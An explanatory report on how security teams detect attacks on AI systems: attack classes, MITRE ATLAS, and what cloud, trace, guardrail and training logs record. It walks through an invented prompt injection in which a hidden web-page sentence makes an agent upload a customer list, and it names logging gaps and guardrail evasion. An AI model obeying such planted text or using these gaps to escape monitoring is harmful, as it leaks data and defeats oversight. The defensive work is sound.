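# Detecting attacks on AI systems with security monitoring

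## How security monitoring works and what AI systems add to it

Security monitoring means collecting records from computers, networks and user accounts and searching them for signs of an intruder. Larger organisations give this work to a security operations centre (SOC), a team that also investigates alerts and responds to intrusions. Smaller ones often hire a SOC from an outside firm. The practice was developed to protect servers, laptops and passwords, but organisations now also run machine-learning models, which people attack in other ways. Attackers feed a model inputs that cause it to make mistakes, copy the model, plant instructions in the documents it reads, or steal the key to the account billed for its use. Only some of these attacks leave traces in the records a SOC already keeps.

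### A stolen password, from log entry to response

In a typical attack, an accountant follows a link in an email to a fake copy of her company's login page and types in her password. At 03:12 that night, someone in another country signs in with it. The company's login service writes a log entry with the time, account, network address, device type and outcome, "success". On its own, the entry looks like thousands of others.

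The entry goes to the SOC's central tool, a SIEM (security information and event management) system. A SIEM collects telemetry, the records that systems produce about their own activity, and runs detection rules on it. A detection rule is a stored query that raises an alert when logged events match a pattern or pass a threshold. Here the rule might look for a successful sign-in from a country where the account has not been used in the past 90 days, followed within an hour by a new setting that forwards the mailbox to an outside address. Both events occur, so the SIEM raises an alert.

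The next step is triage, in which an analyst first examines the alert to decide whether it needs investigation. The analyst checks whether the accountant is travelling, whether the address belongs to the company's own remote-access service, and what the account did next. If nobody can explain the sign-in, the SOC responds by ending the open sessions, resetting the password, deleting the forwarding setting and searching the logs for the same network address on other accounts.

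Any of these steps can fail, even on ordinary networks. In August 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency described simulated attacks its staff had carried out on two organisations at their request. *CISA Publishes Critical Infrastructure Red Team Findings* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the testers at one organisation broke into several workstations, raised their privileges and moved on to further systems without the SOC ever flagging them. At the other, the SOC caught and isolated the first attempt. It is fair to judge how well SOCs do with AI against this range of results.

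Detection rules come in two broad kinds. A signature rule describes something that defenders already know to be bad: the fingerprint of a malicious file, say, or an address that criminals used last month. It is cheap to run, and the analyst can see at once why it fired, but it misses whatever nobody has described yet. An anomaly rule starts from a baseline, a record of normal behaviour, and fires when new behaviour departs from it. It can catch a new attack. It will also fire when the accountant goes on holiday. (The rule in the example mixes the two: the unfamiliar country is an anomaly, while forwarding mail to an outside address is a known trick.)

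Neither signatures nor anomaly rules transfer easily to models. Signatures work when attacks recur in a recognisable form, but an attacker who writes in plain English can reword an instruction endlessly. Anomaly rules need a stable definition of normal, but what people send to a model changes with the season, the news and the product. Machine-learning engineers call this change drift, and it can happen without an attack.

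### The stages of an AI system

*SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a security framework from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, divides an AI system into four elements: the environment (network, computing hardware, storage), the platform (operating system and software), the model, and the data that trained it. SOCs have long experience with environments and platforms, but models and training data are newer to them. Following a system through its life helps show what an attacker might want with its model and training data.

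To build an AI model, data engineers first collect text, images or transaction records from company databases, suppliers or public web pages. An attacker at this stage wants to steal the data or add examples that change how the finished model behaves. An attacker who puts those examples on a public web page never accesses the company's network.

Machine-learning engineers train models on clusters of graphics processors, which are often rented. Computing time on these processors is worth stealing, and someone who can alter the training code can alter the model. It may be unclear who is responsible for detecting such attacks. According to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, draft guidance on AI data centres from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats security as a shared responsibility of the data-centre operator, its tenants and the model's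 owner. Evidence of a single attack could therefore be spread across the logs of three organisations.

Training produces a file of numbers, the model's weights. Platform engineers store this file in an internal registry or a cloud storage account, and developers of open models put theirs on public sites for anyone to download. An attacker wants to steal the file or plant a malicious one. In guidance written jointly with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, the Australian Signals Directorate (2024) describes the weights as particularly critical to protect because they are the product of the computing power, data and engineering that went into training. It also advises organisations to inspect an imported model in a separate secure zone before running it.

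Inference is the everyday running of the model, in which somebody sends an input and gets an answer back. The company's own application team may run the model, or a cloud provider may run it and sell access through a programming interface (an API). Attackers at this stage want to make the model give wrong answers, obtain confidential data, copy the model, or use it for free.

AI systems also include agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling tools, such as a search engine, an email account or a command line, and acting on the results. Product teams run some agents centrally, and employees install others on their own laptops. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes agents as a valuable target because they commonly hold more permissions than standard user accounts. Zeltser's *Making Sense of Security for AI* lists agent identities as one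 of eight kinds of AI asset that a company has to defend.

Most organisations see only the later part of this chain. Kressel and colleagues point out that large language models cost so much to train that most organisations will acquire one from somebody else, with little or no means of judging the risk of running it. Data collection and training happened at another company, so the buyer's SOC has no log of either.

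### Attack classes, sorted by the traces they leave

Evasion means altering an input so that the model gets it wrong. For a classifier *f* and an input *x*, the attacker looks for a change δ, small or harmless enough to leave the input usable, such that *f*(*x* + δ) differs from *f*(*x*). The attacker might change a few pixels in a photograph, or pad a malicious program until an AI-based scanner passes it as safe.

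Data poisoning means planting training examples that make the trained model behave as the attacker wants. A common aim is a backdoor, which leaves the model working normally until an input contains a trigger the attacker chose, such as an odd phrase.

In model extraction, an attacker copies a model's abilities by sending it many questions and storing each one with its answer. People call this a distillation attack when the answers are used to train another model. The copy is valuable in itself, but Microsoft found that stealing a model was often a step towards evading it. An attacker with a copy can test many altered inputs in private and send the victim only the one that works, so a detector that counts failed attempts will miss the attack.

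Prompt injection means planting instructions in a model's input that make it act against its operator's or user's wishes. The attacker may type them in directly or hide them in a web page or email that the model will read on someone else's behalf. Infosecurity Magazine's *Understand How AI Systems Can Be Attacked, and Defend Them* contrasts this with SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. SQL injection exploits a flaw in syntax, and programmers can reliably prevent it by passing the data separately from the command. A language model receives both instructions and data as ordinary text, and prompt injection exploits the model's intended function of following instructions. The article describes a complete fix as unlikely.

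The remaining classes look more like conventional crime. A malicious model file contains program code along with the weights, and the code runs when somebody loads the file. Some formats allow this, including Python's widely used pickle. In credential theft and takeover of compute, an attacker steals a password or API key, or breaks into a server full of graphics processors, and uses the victim's computing power. Security researchers call it LLMjacking when the attacker uses stolen credentials to run language models at the victim's expense.

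*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), maintained by NIST, is the standard taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. In November 2026, NIST released a draft of the next edition, which concentrates on attacks on agents (NIST, 2026). The draft organises its material by type of learning method, stage of the life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. This arrangement suits people who design defences, but an analyst who has to explain an alert needs to know which records could contain the evidence.

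| Attack class | Where the traces lie | What an analyst might find |
|---|---|---|
| Credential theft, takeover of compute | Ordinary intrusion records | Sign-ins from new places, newly created keys, a jump in the bill |
| Malicious model file | Ordinary intrusion records | A program that loads a model, then opens a command shell or contacts an unknown server |
| Evasion | Model inputs and outputs only | An altered input, and a wrong answer that someone may notice later |
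| Model extraction | Model inputs and outputs only | Masses of systematic questions from valid accounts |
| Prompt injection, model without tools | Model inputs and outputs only | Planted text, and an answer that obeys it |
| Prompt injection, agent with tools | Both | Planted text, followed by file access, emails or network connections |
| Data poisoning | Both, if the attacker broke in | A change to stored training data, and later the odd behaviour it causes |

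The boundaries between rows are less clear than the table suggests. Poisoning through a public web page involves no break-in, so it leaves traces only in the training data and the model's later behavior. An attacker who spreads an extraction campaign over hundreds of accounts leaves sign-up, payment and network records, although no single account has done anything a SOC would call an intrusion. Microsoft has seen attackers combine phishing and movement through the network with techniques aimed at the model, so an attack that belongs in the middle rows may also leave traces listed in the top ones.

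For the attacks in the top rows, a SOC mostly needs to extend its existing work to some new machines and accounts. Those in the middle rows are harder to detect. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* summarises the findings of a May 2026 NIST workshop on AI incidents, which had more than 400 participants. The findings include a warning that conventional monitoring of networks, devices and identities may miss prompt injection, changes in a model's behaviour and unauthorised actions by agents. Attacks that leave both sorts of trace ought to give defenders the best chance of detection, because a suspicious prompt and a suspicious file transfer can confirm each other, provided somebody keeps both records and can join them.

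### ATT&CK and ATLAS

Security teams take most of their shared vocabulary for attacks from ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of what intruders do. ATT&CK is arranged as a matrix. Each column is a tactic, meaning what the attacker is trying to achieve at that point, and lists techniques for achieving it, some with sub-techniques. In the accountant's case, signing in with a valid account falls under the tactic Initial Access, and forwarding her mail falls under Collection. SOCs label their detection rules with ATT&CK entries to see which behaviours the rules cover.

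According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the ATT&CK release of 13 October 2026 has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks. It also lists 106 data components, which are the kinds of record a defender can search, such as the creation of a logon session or the start of a process. Some of its new techniques concern AI, so ATT&CK and its AI counterpart are no longer clearly separate.

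That counterpart began in October 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which Microsoft and MITRE released with contributions from 11 organisations, including IBM, Nvidia and Bosch. Microsoft had surveyed 28 businesses, and 25 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. Security analysts in particular tended to see the danger as a future problem. The matrix's designers made it for this group and copied the structure of ATT&CK so that analysts would not have to learn a second system.

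The matrix grew into ATLAS, the Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems. ATLAS now has 16 tactics, 14 of which correspond to tactics in ATT&CK. The other two are AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging. AI Model Access covers access to a model, from use of a public API to full knowledge of its internals. AI Attack Staging covers preparations such as training a substitute model or crafting altered inputs. MITRE notes that attackers can do some of this staging offline, which makes it difficult to mitigate. The victim's logs will not record this offline work.

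ATLAS is updated often, so its size depends on the release. In September 2025 it held 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports a move to monthly releases and many new entries, many of them about agents and language models. The most recent full count, in *What is MITRE ATLAS?* by the security company Expel (updated 12 August 2026), is 101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques. Published totals disagree partly because some writers add techniques and sub-techniques together. EC-Council, a training company, lists 170 techniques, 57 case studies and 35 mitigations. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* sensibly recommends citing a release rather than a number.

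Since September 2025 MITRE has labelled each technique in the catalogue by the evidence for it, because a listed attack is not necessarily common. "Feasible" means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting, "Demonstrated" is the next level up, and "Realized" means that real attackers have used it. A SOC with limited time can start with the "Realized" techniques.

### Attack, misuse and failure

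Suppose a dashboard shows that a company's spending on its language model tripled overnight. A thief may be using a stolen key, a paying customer may be using the company's chatbot to write malware, or an agent may have hit a bug and called the same tool forty thousand times. The graph looks the same in each case, but the company would need to revoke the key in the first, ban the customer in the second, and fix the bug in the third.

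An attack targets the model or the people who run and rely on it, whereas in misuse the model helps its user harm a victim who is usually elsewhere. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. According to IT-Online's summary, *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026), 67% of them had used AI to prepare attacks, for instance by writing malware, and 6.5% had used it to help them move around inside a network they had already entered. None of this required breaking into Anthropic. The victims' SOCs could see the resulting intrusions, but the conversations with the model were in Anthropic's records.

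The usual signs of a dangerous adversary were also weak indicators in those records. The least skilled account holders used about 16 distinct ATT&CK techniques on average and the most skilled used about 20, so the number of techniques did little to distinguish them. The stage of an attack at which they used AI was a better indicator.

A failure involves no adversary. Kressel and colleagues remind security assessors that accidents can have much the same consequences as attacks, and MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* notes that a technically secure system can still do harm through wrong outputs or unintended actions. NIST is considering separate guidance, with one part for cybersecurity incidents and another for misuse and malfunction together. A SOC also needs to distinguish misuse from malfunction, because only misuse involves a culprit who will try again.

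Some cases fit more than one category. A paying customer who extracts a model, or a user who talks a chatbot out of its safety rules, is both misusing an account and attacking the model. Failures can be equally hard to classify, because a poisoned model and a carelessly trained one may give the same wrong answer. They differ in how the bad examples got into the training data, which nobody can determine from the answer alone.

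## What AI systems record about themselves

To tell an attack from a bug, an analyst needs to know who called a model, what they sent, what came back and what happened next. No single log holds all of that. A request to a company's chatbot passes through the company's network, the application's code, a cloud provider's account system and the model service. Each can write its own logs if someone has turned logging on. Product documentation is the best public evidence of what these logs contain, although it describes what a system can log, not what a particular company keeps.

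### Network, identity and control-plane logs

A SOC already collects the outermost records. A network log typically gives the time of a connection, the address at each end and the number of bytes sent each way. Identity logs record sign-ins like the one with the accountant's stolen password, and identity services generally write these logs without any configuration. Network logging varies more. Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers, for instance, have to switch on traffic logs for their virtual networks.

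These logs can reveal a stolen account, or a server that loads a new model file and then contacts an unknown address. They rarely show prompts, because applications encrypt their traffic to model services. They also don't record a thief's use of a stolen API key from a home computer, because that traffic goes directly to the cloud provider and never crosses the victim's network.

In that case, the victim needs the provider's control-plane log, which records who called or changed a cloud service but usually not the content sent to it. AWS calls this log CloudTrail, and its service for running language models is Bedrock. AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail* includes a sample entry for a call to an image model. The entry lists the user, access key, time, source address, calling software, operation (InvokeModel) and model name. It contains no prompt, and the response field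 is empty.

CloudTrail logs management events by default, but data events cost extra and customers have to request them. The usual calls to a Bedrock model, InvokeModel and Converse, are management events. A customer who has never changed the settings can therefore still see that a test account's key called an expensive model from an unfamiliar address at 3 a.m. Calls to an agent that Bedrock hosts (InvokeAgent) and searches of a document store (Retrieve) are data events, so the same customer has no record of them. The default history covers only recent events, and to keep them longer the customer has to set up what AWS calls a trail.

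Bedrock has a second address, bedrock-mantle, which accepts calls written for OpenAI's and Anthropic's software. According to AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail*, model calls through this address are data events. CloudTrail does not record these by default, so a SOC will not learn that someone called a model unless somebody switches the logging on. Even then, existing searches may miss the calls because the entries carry a different source name from those of the main address. An extra field in these entries shows whether the caller used a bearer token, a credential that works for anyone who has a copy.

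Control-plane logs are good evidence of credential theft and LLMjacking, and the number of calls they record can hint at model extraction. However, streamed calls are easy to count twice. When a model streams its answer word by word, CloudTrail writes a second entry at the end with the same operation name, user and address as the first. This entry adds the number of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write and that providers usually bill for. A rule meant to fire at 500 calls an hour will therefore fire at 250 streamed calls unless it filters on the event type.

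Some attacks also require changes to settings, and CloudTrail logs most of these changes by default. AWS gives the example of a user who signs in from a new location and then removes a model's safety filters or changes where its training data is stored. GuardDuty, a threat-detection service that AWS sells, searches the log for such sequences.

### Invocation logs

An invocation log records each call to a model and may include the prompt and response. On Amazon Bedrock, it is off by default. AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* lists its fields: time, account, region, request ID, operation, model, the caller's identity, the full request and response, and a token count for each. An analyst can use the log to read the planted instruction in a prompt injection, or to see that one account has asked forty thousand near-identical questions about contract law. For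 a classifier, the equivalent log would contain the altered input of an evasion attack but would not mark it as altered.

Bedrock fills in every field except one, which holds free-form tags that the caller supplies, such as a team name. An attacker with a stolen key can leave the tags out or copy someone else's. The identity field is safer to rely on. AWS publishes a query that adds up tokens by identity for cost control, and a SOC could run it every hour to look for extraction or a stolen key.

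The log has several gaps that an attacker might fall into by luck or find on purpose:

- It covers one AWS region at a time. A thief who calls the model in a region where nobody has switched logging on leaves no prompt behind.
- It does not cover calls through bedrock-mantle.
- Customers choose which types of data to log, out of text, images, embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) and video. A company that logs only text may miss an instruction hidden in a picture.
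- Requests and responses larger than 100 KB go into separate storage, and the log entry contains only a pointer. A SIEM that collects just the entries will lack the longest prompts, which are often the ones that include a web page or document from outside.

An intruder with enough permissions can also delete the logging configuration. The deletion is a management event, so CloudTrail records it by default, and it is an obvious trigger for a detection rule.

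### Application traces and the OpenTelemetry conventions

The application that calls the model can record its own activity in traces. A trace links the records of all the steps that serve one request. Each step is recorded as a span, with a start time, an end time and a set of named fields, and all the spans in a trace share a trace ID. Engineers mostly use traces to find out why a request was slow or failed, but an analyst can also use them to reconstruct what the application did.

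Traces help a SOC only if different applications use the same names for the same things. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for telemetry, has written conventions for generative AI. They give a field name, starting with "gen_ai", to each fact about a model call, and a level that tells software authors whether to record it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* sets the following levels for a call to a model:

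| Level | Main fields |
|---|---|
| Required | Type of operation, such as chat; provider |
| Required under stated conditions | Model requested; conversation ID; type of error |
| Recommended | Model that answered; response ID; token counts; why the model stopped; settings such as temperature |
| Opt-in | System instructions; input messages; output messages; definitions of the available tools |

None of these fields identifies the person who made the request or the address it came from. The conventions are meant for people who run applications, who rarely need that information. An analyst has to get the user's identity from another span in the same trace, typically the one that records the application receiving the request. If the developers did not record it there, the trace can show that someone extracted the model but not who did.

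Even the provider field needs checking, because many companies offer models through copies of OpenAI's interface and the calling software may not be able to distinguish these companies. OpenTelemetry therefore asks software authors to fill in the field to the best of their knowledge. The server address is a better guide to where a prompt went.

All of the gen_ai fields have "Development" status, so the project may still change them, and it has done so often. Greptime (2026), which makes a database for telemetry, lists changes in each of five successive versions. Version 1.37 renamed the provider field, previously gen_ai.system, and reorganised the chat history. Earlier versions had recorded each message as a separate event, so long conversations produced a large number of events that were hard to query. Version 1.39 added conventions for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting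 models to tools, and version 1.40 added a span for document retrieval.

These changes matter to a SOC because a query for a field that no longer exists returns no results, just as it would if there were no matching activity. OpenTelemetry has tried to reduce the problem by telling existing software to keep producing the old names until its users ask for the new ones, so two applications in the same company can follow different versions. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved the AI conventions to their own repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by 21 August. Detection rules that use these fields should probably match both old and new names, with an added alert for when the data stops arriving.

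Sampling also suits engineers better than analysts. Busy applications often keep only a fraction of their traces, because engineers can diagnose slowness from a few slow requests. If an application keeps 1 trace in 20 at random, a single malicious request has a 5% chance of leaving one. For an attack of *n* requests, the chance of keeping at least one trace is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or about 40% for ten requests. That might be enough to notice an extraction campaign, but sampling would usually miss a prompt injection that needs only one request.

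### Why prompts stay out of most traces

OpenTelemetry advises software authors not to record instructions, inputs and outputs by default, but to let users opt in. The most obvious reason is privacy, because people paste medical histories, salaries and passwords into chatbots, and a company that logs every prompt creates a second store of that material. OpenTelemetry cites regulation and the need for separate access rules. An engineer who may look at response times should not necessarily be able to read what customers wrote.

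The next reason is size. At roughly four characters per token, the 18,694 input tokens in AWS's example are about 75 KB of text, so a service that handled a million such calls a day would log 75 GB of prompts daily. Chat logs grow faster than the conversations they record, because applications usually resend the conversation so far with each new message. If every exchange adds *k* kilobytes, the inputs logged over *n* turns total *k*·*n*(*n* + 1)/2. A 20-turn conversation with 2 KB per turn contains 40 KB of text but takes up 420 KB in the log.

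A draft international standard on AI logging warns that logging can reduce an AI system's performance and increase its footprint.

OpenTelemetry describes two ways to opt in to recording the text. An application can put the text directly on its spans, which the project considers best suited to test environments or to cases where volume and privacy law pose no problem. For production, it recommends storing the text elsewhere, under separate access controls, and putting only a reference on the span. The application can store this text even for traces that sampling discards, which also solves the 1-in-20 sampling problem. However, the project has not yet documented a common way to write the reference, so an analyst with five applications may need five ways of looking up a prompt. Software may also shorten long messages before storing them, which could remove a planted instruction.

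With default settings, a SOC may know that someone called a model but not what they sent it. It can investigate stolen keys, unusual spending and, to some extent, extraction. It has almost no evidence of prompt injection or evasion, because that evidence is mainly in the content. The defaults were reasonable for software that measures performance, but someone has to change them before an attack, because past prompts can't be logged afterward.

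### Guardrail verdicts and agent records

A guardrail is a filter that checks text entering or leaving a model. A SOC can collect its verdicts without collecting the text, which partly avoids the privacy problem. In AWS's sample verdict, a Bedrock guardrail blocked an input for violent content (with high confidence) and for containing an email address. The entry includes neither the violent passage nor the address. CloudTrail treats verdicts as data events, so it does not log them by default. When several guardrails check the same text, the entry lists all their findings but does not show which guardrail made each one.

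MITRE advises organisations to log guardrail decisions and to use observed failures to improve detection. These decisions are good evidence of attempted attacks. A run of 30 blocked prompts from one account is worth investigating, particularly if the blocks then stop while the account stays active, since the user may have found a wording that works. But a prompt that gets past the guardrail produces no block, and an attacker who tested the wording elsewhere may never trigger one.

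Agents need more records because they act as well as answer. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines a span for starting an agent, with fields for its name, ID, version and conversation. Related spans cover searches of a document store and the use of a tool. By default, a tool span contains the tool's name and, where available, an ID for the call. The arguments and result are recorded only if the application opts in, so a default trace could show that an agent used a tool called read_file but not which file it read. Retrieved documents are also opt-in, and an application that opts in might still record only an ID and a relevance score for each.

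Whether the span exists depends on how the developers built the agent. An application's own code often runs the tools directly, and automatic instrumentation may not cover those calls. OpenTelemetry encourages developers to add tracing by hand where it doesn't, but a tool added in a hurry may run for months without a span.

### What ATLAS and the draft ISO standard ask for

Default logging falls well short of what security bodies recommend. In ATLAS, MITRE lists AI Telemetry Logging (AML.M0024) as a countermeasure and tells organisations to log the inputs and outputs of deployed models. For agents, it also recommends logging the intermediate steps of their actions and decisions, their data access, their tool use, any commands that install software, and the agent's identity. MITRE suggests that logging may also deter attackers who want to stay hidden.

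OpenTelemetry leaves out inputs, outputs and the details of tool use by default. This doesn't exactly conflict with MITRE's advice, since users can opt in to recording everything on MITRE's list. MITRE is mainly concerned that nobody will be able to reconstruct an attack, while OpenTelemetry is concerned that logs will fill up with other people's secrets. MITRE's AML.M0024 is only a paragraph long and doesn't specify field names, retention periods or who may read the prompts, so it does little to help a company weigh these risks.

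ISO/IEC 24970, a draft international standard on AI system logging, goes into more detail. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reproduces part of the version that national standards bodies voted on between November 2025 and February 2026. The draft lists events that should trigger a log entry, including potential attacks, unusual inputs, user requests and their outcomes, and model drift. It requires developers to explain how they chose which events to log and to specify what the system does when its log storage fills up. The storage requirement matters for security because an attacker could try to fill the log before carrying out the main attack.

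The draft makes risk the main basis for deciding what to log and leaves each organisation to assess that risk. This is sensible for a document that has to cover both film recommenders and medical scanners, but two companies could follow it and keep very different records. Some of its triggers also work only once an attack has been detected. If a monitor misses an adversarial attack, the only record will be whatever the system logs about ordinary requests. Similarly, the draft's example of logging more frequently during a cyberattack would help with the later stages of an intrusion but not the first.

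According to the standard's introduction, developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that the standard had reached its final draft by June 2026 but was not yet finished. It is tied to Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically. A companion European standard, at an earlier stage, is meant to connect the technical text to the law. Companies that sell high-risk systems in Europe may keep better logs for regulators than they have kept for their own security operations centers (SOCs).

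### Records from training

AML.M0024 covers record-keeping for models in use, but training leaves different traces. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), a survey of attacks on the systems that build and run models, sorts ATLAS techniques by the phase of work in which they occur. MITRE warns in its catalogue that intruders may move from elsewhere in a network to model registries, notebooks and training pipelines. Many of these systems began as tools for researchers, and a SOC may not collect their logs.

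**Job submissions.** When a customer fine-tunes a model through bedrock-mantle (trains an existing model further on the customer's own examples), CloudTrail logs the request by default. According to AWS, the log entry includes the model, training file, validation file and training method. For reinforcement learning, in which a scoring program rewards good answers, the entry also names that program. An intruder who replaced the scoring program could change what the model learned without changing the training data, and this field might be the only sign of the attack.

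However, CloudTrail does not log the upload of the training file by default, so an analyst could see that a job used an unfamiliar file but not who uploaded it.

**Cluster audit logs.** Companies that train their own models often manage their machines with Kubernetes, software that assigns programs to servers. If an administrator has written an audit policy, Kubernetes can log who asked to run which program, when, and with what permissions. This log is the best place to look for signs of stolen compute, such as a job submitted by an account that has never trained anything. It may also show someone opening a command line inside a running training job, which is one way to tamper with the code or copy the weights.

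**GPU use.** GPUs report their utilization, memory use and power draw. These figures do not identify a user, so they are most useful when compared with the job schedule. If the scheduler assigned 400 GPU-hours on Tuesday and the readings show 560 hours of heavy use, someone ran 160 hours of work outside the schedule. A cluster that is always full has no idle time, so stolen work would show up as legitimate jobs running slowly. Cryptocurrency miners have also hidden their GPU use.

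**Dataset reads and writes.** A change to stored training data is the clearest sign of poisoning by an intruder. AWS treats reading or writing a stored file as a data event, so this logging is also off by default. Evidence of a single task can also be spread across several services. AWS's *CloudTrail management events in model evaluation jobs* lists four services that produce data events for one model evaluation, covering the model calls, the human reviewers, the stored files and the encryption keys.

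A log of writes shows who changed a file, but not whether the change was malicious. It also helps to store a cryptographic hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file does, and compare it with a new hash just before training. MITRE recommends keeping a history of each dataset's source and every modification. These measures don't catch poisoning through a public web page, because the file hasn't changed since the company downloaded it. But if researchers later discover that a website was poisoned, a company with good records can find out which of its models were trained on data from that site.

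**Registry changes and checkpoint access.** A useful registry log shows who added, replaced or approved each version of a model. An unexplained replacement could mean that someone planted a malicious file. Checkpoints are copies of the weights that engineers save every few hours during training so that they don't lose weeks of work in a crash. They are nearly as valuable as the finished model and often less well guarded. Usually only the training job writes them and a few test programs read them, so an employee's personal account reading every checkpoint file in a row would stand out.

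**Outbound traffic.** Stealing a large model's weights means sending out a lot of data. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 GB, which takes a little over three hours to send at 100 megabits per second. A SOC that knows a training cluster normally sends out very little should notice that. A thief who sent 1 GB a day would blend in much better but would need 140 days, and the model might be out of date by then. Traffic volume is not a reliable sign of theft for a small model of 4 GB, since a single video call can move a comparable amount of data.

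The table lists each record with the attack classes it can contain evidence of. The defaults are those of AWS and OpenTelemetry where their documentation covers the record.

| Record | On by default? | Attack classes it can help reveal | Main thing missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network and identity logs | Sign-ins usually, network traffic often not | Credential theft; malicious model file; data leaving after a prompt injection | Prompts and responses |
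| Control-plane log | Yes for ordinary Bedrock calls, no for bedrock-mantle calls and hosted agents | Credential theft; LLMjacking; extraction, by volume | Prompts and responses |
| Invocation log | No | Prompt injection; extraction; evasion; odd behaviour from a poisoned model | What an agent's tools did |
| Application trace | Metadata yes, once developers add tracing; text no | Extraction, by volume; with text, prompt injection | Often the user's identity |
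| Guardrail verdicts | No | Prompt injection attempts that the filter recognised | Attacks that it missed |
| Agent tool and retrieval spans | Tool names yes, arguments and documents no | Prompt injection of an agent with tools | Tools without tracing |
| Job submissions, cluster audit log | Fine-tuning requests yes, cluster log depends on policy | Takeover of compute; poisoning through a swapped file or scoring program | Contents of the files |
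| GPU use | Depends on the cluster | Takeover of compute | Who ran the work |
| Dataset reads and writes | No | Poisoning by an intruder | Data poisoned before download |
| Registry and checkpoint access | Depends on the product | Theft of weights; malicious model file | Copies made elsewhere |
| Outbound traffic from the cluster | Often not | Theft of weights; malicious model file | Slow or small transfers |

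### One planted web page, layer by layer

Suppose an employee asks her company's research agent to summarise a supplier's web page. An attacker has hidden a sentence on the page telling the agent to open the customer list and upload it to a certain address. The agent runs on a company server, calls a model through Bedrock's Converse operation, and has tools for fetching pages, reading files and uploading them. The attack is invented, but the records follow the formats described above.

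| Time | What happens | Record with default settings | What content capture adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02:07 | The employee makes her request | Agent span with agent ID and conversation ID | "Summarise this page" |
| 14:02:08 | The model asks for the page | CloudTrail entry for Converse; model span with token counts | The page's address |
| 14:02:09 | The agent fetches it | Tool span, fetch_page; network log of a connection to the supplier | The page, with the planted sentence |
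| 14:02:12 | The model asks for a file | Second Converse entry; model span with many more input tokens | The file's path |
| 14:02:13 | The agent opens the file | Tool span, read_file; a file-server entry, if the company logs file access | The customer list |
| 14:02:15 | The model asks for an upload | Third Converse entry; model span | The attacker's address |
| 14:02:16 | The agent sends the file | Tool span, upload_file; network log of data going to an unfamiliar address | The arguments of the upload |
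| 14:02:18 | The model writes its answer | Fourth Converse entry; model span | A harmless summary |

CloudTrail alone shows the analyst four normal calls by an account that makes thousands a day. The default trace is more helpful because it shows that the agent fetched a page, read a file and uploaded something. Those steps are unusual for writing a summary, but the analyst does not know that the employee asked for one. The employee might have asked the agent to check the supplier's upload instructions and send the supplier a file.

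An analyst can tell from the captured text whether the employee asked for the file to be sent. OpenTelemetry's message format labels each piece of text with its origin, such as the user, the model or a tool. Here the instruction to upload the customer list appears in a result from the page-fetching tool, not in the employee's message.

To see all this at once, the analyst has to join the records. The trace ID connects the spans, and a tool-call ID connects the model's request for a tool to the span in which the tool ran. CloudTrail and the invocation log identify each model call by a request ID instead, and neither has a standard field for the trace ID. Developers can link these logs to the trace by saving the AWS request ID on the model span, or by putting the trace ID among the caller-supplied tags, which then appear in the invocation log. Either change takes a few lines of code, but it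 has to be made before the incident.

The file server and network logs contain neither ID. The analyst can match their entries by account, server and time, which works if the agent was serving one person at 14:02. If it was serving forty people through the same service account, the analyst may be unable to tell whose conversation caused the upload. The simplest remedy is for each tool to write its own log line with the trace ID, the file or address, and the exact time.

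Attackers can also spread an attack over more than one trace. MITRE's catalogue includes a demonstration against Google's Gemini in which planted instructions triggered a tool only after the user's next message. Each message may start a new trace, so an analyst would need the conversation ID to connect the two halves of the attack. In a demonstration against ChatGPT, an instruction hidden in a shared document wrote false facts into the chatbot's long-term memory. The false facts persisted across separate chats, so a conversation ID would not link the later chats to the original one. MITRE advises recording the source of every update to an agent's memory, which would at least let an analyst trace the false facts back to the document.

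### When the log itself is wrong

A SOC also depends on the provider to fill in the fields correctly. In July 2024 researchers at Sysdig, a cloud-security company, noticed that CloudTrail had begun to log some failed Bedrock calls as if they had succeeded (Brucato, 2024, *Bedrock Slip*). Until 8 July, a call with an invalid setting, such as a maximum answer length of −1, produced a log entry with an error code and an error message. After that date the caller still received the error, but both fields were missing from the entry.

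Attackers make such calls on purpose to test stolen keys. An error about an invalid setting suggests that the key has permission to use the model, and the attacker learns this without generating any text. Sysdig had seen several attackers do this. Without the error code, a SOC could no longer identify these probes. The fault could also cause false alarms, because many detection rules ignore failed calls to limit alerts, and the failed calls now looked successful.

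Sysdig reported the problem to AWS on 17 July. AWS confirmed it five days later and reported a fix on 9 August, which Sysdig verified. The fault had lasted about a month, and Brucato judges that it affected only the detection of reconnaissance and exposed no customer data. Sysdig also asked about some invalid Converse calls that left no entry. AWS engineers explained in November that this was intended but not yet documented. The software on the caller's computer rejects certain bad settings before it contacts AWS. These calls give a thief no advantage, because the software rejects them before the key is checked.

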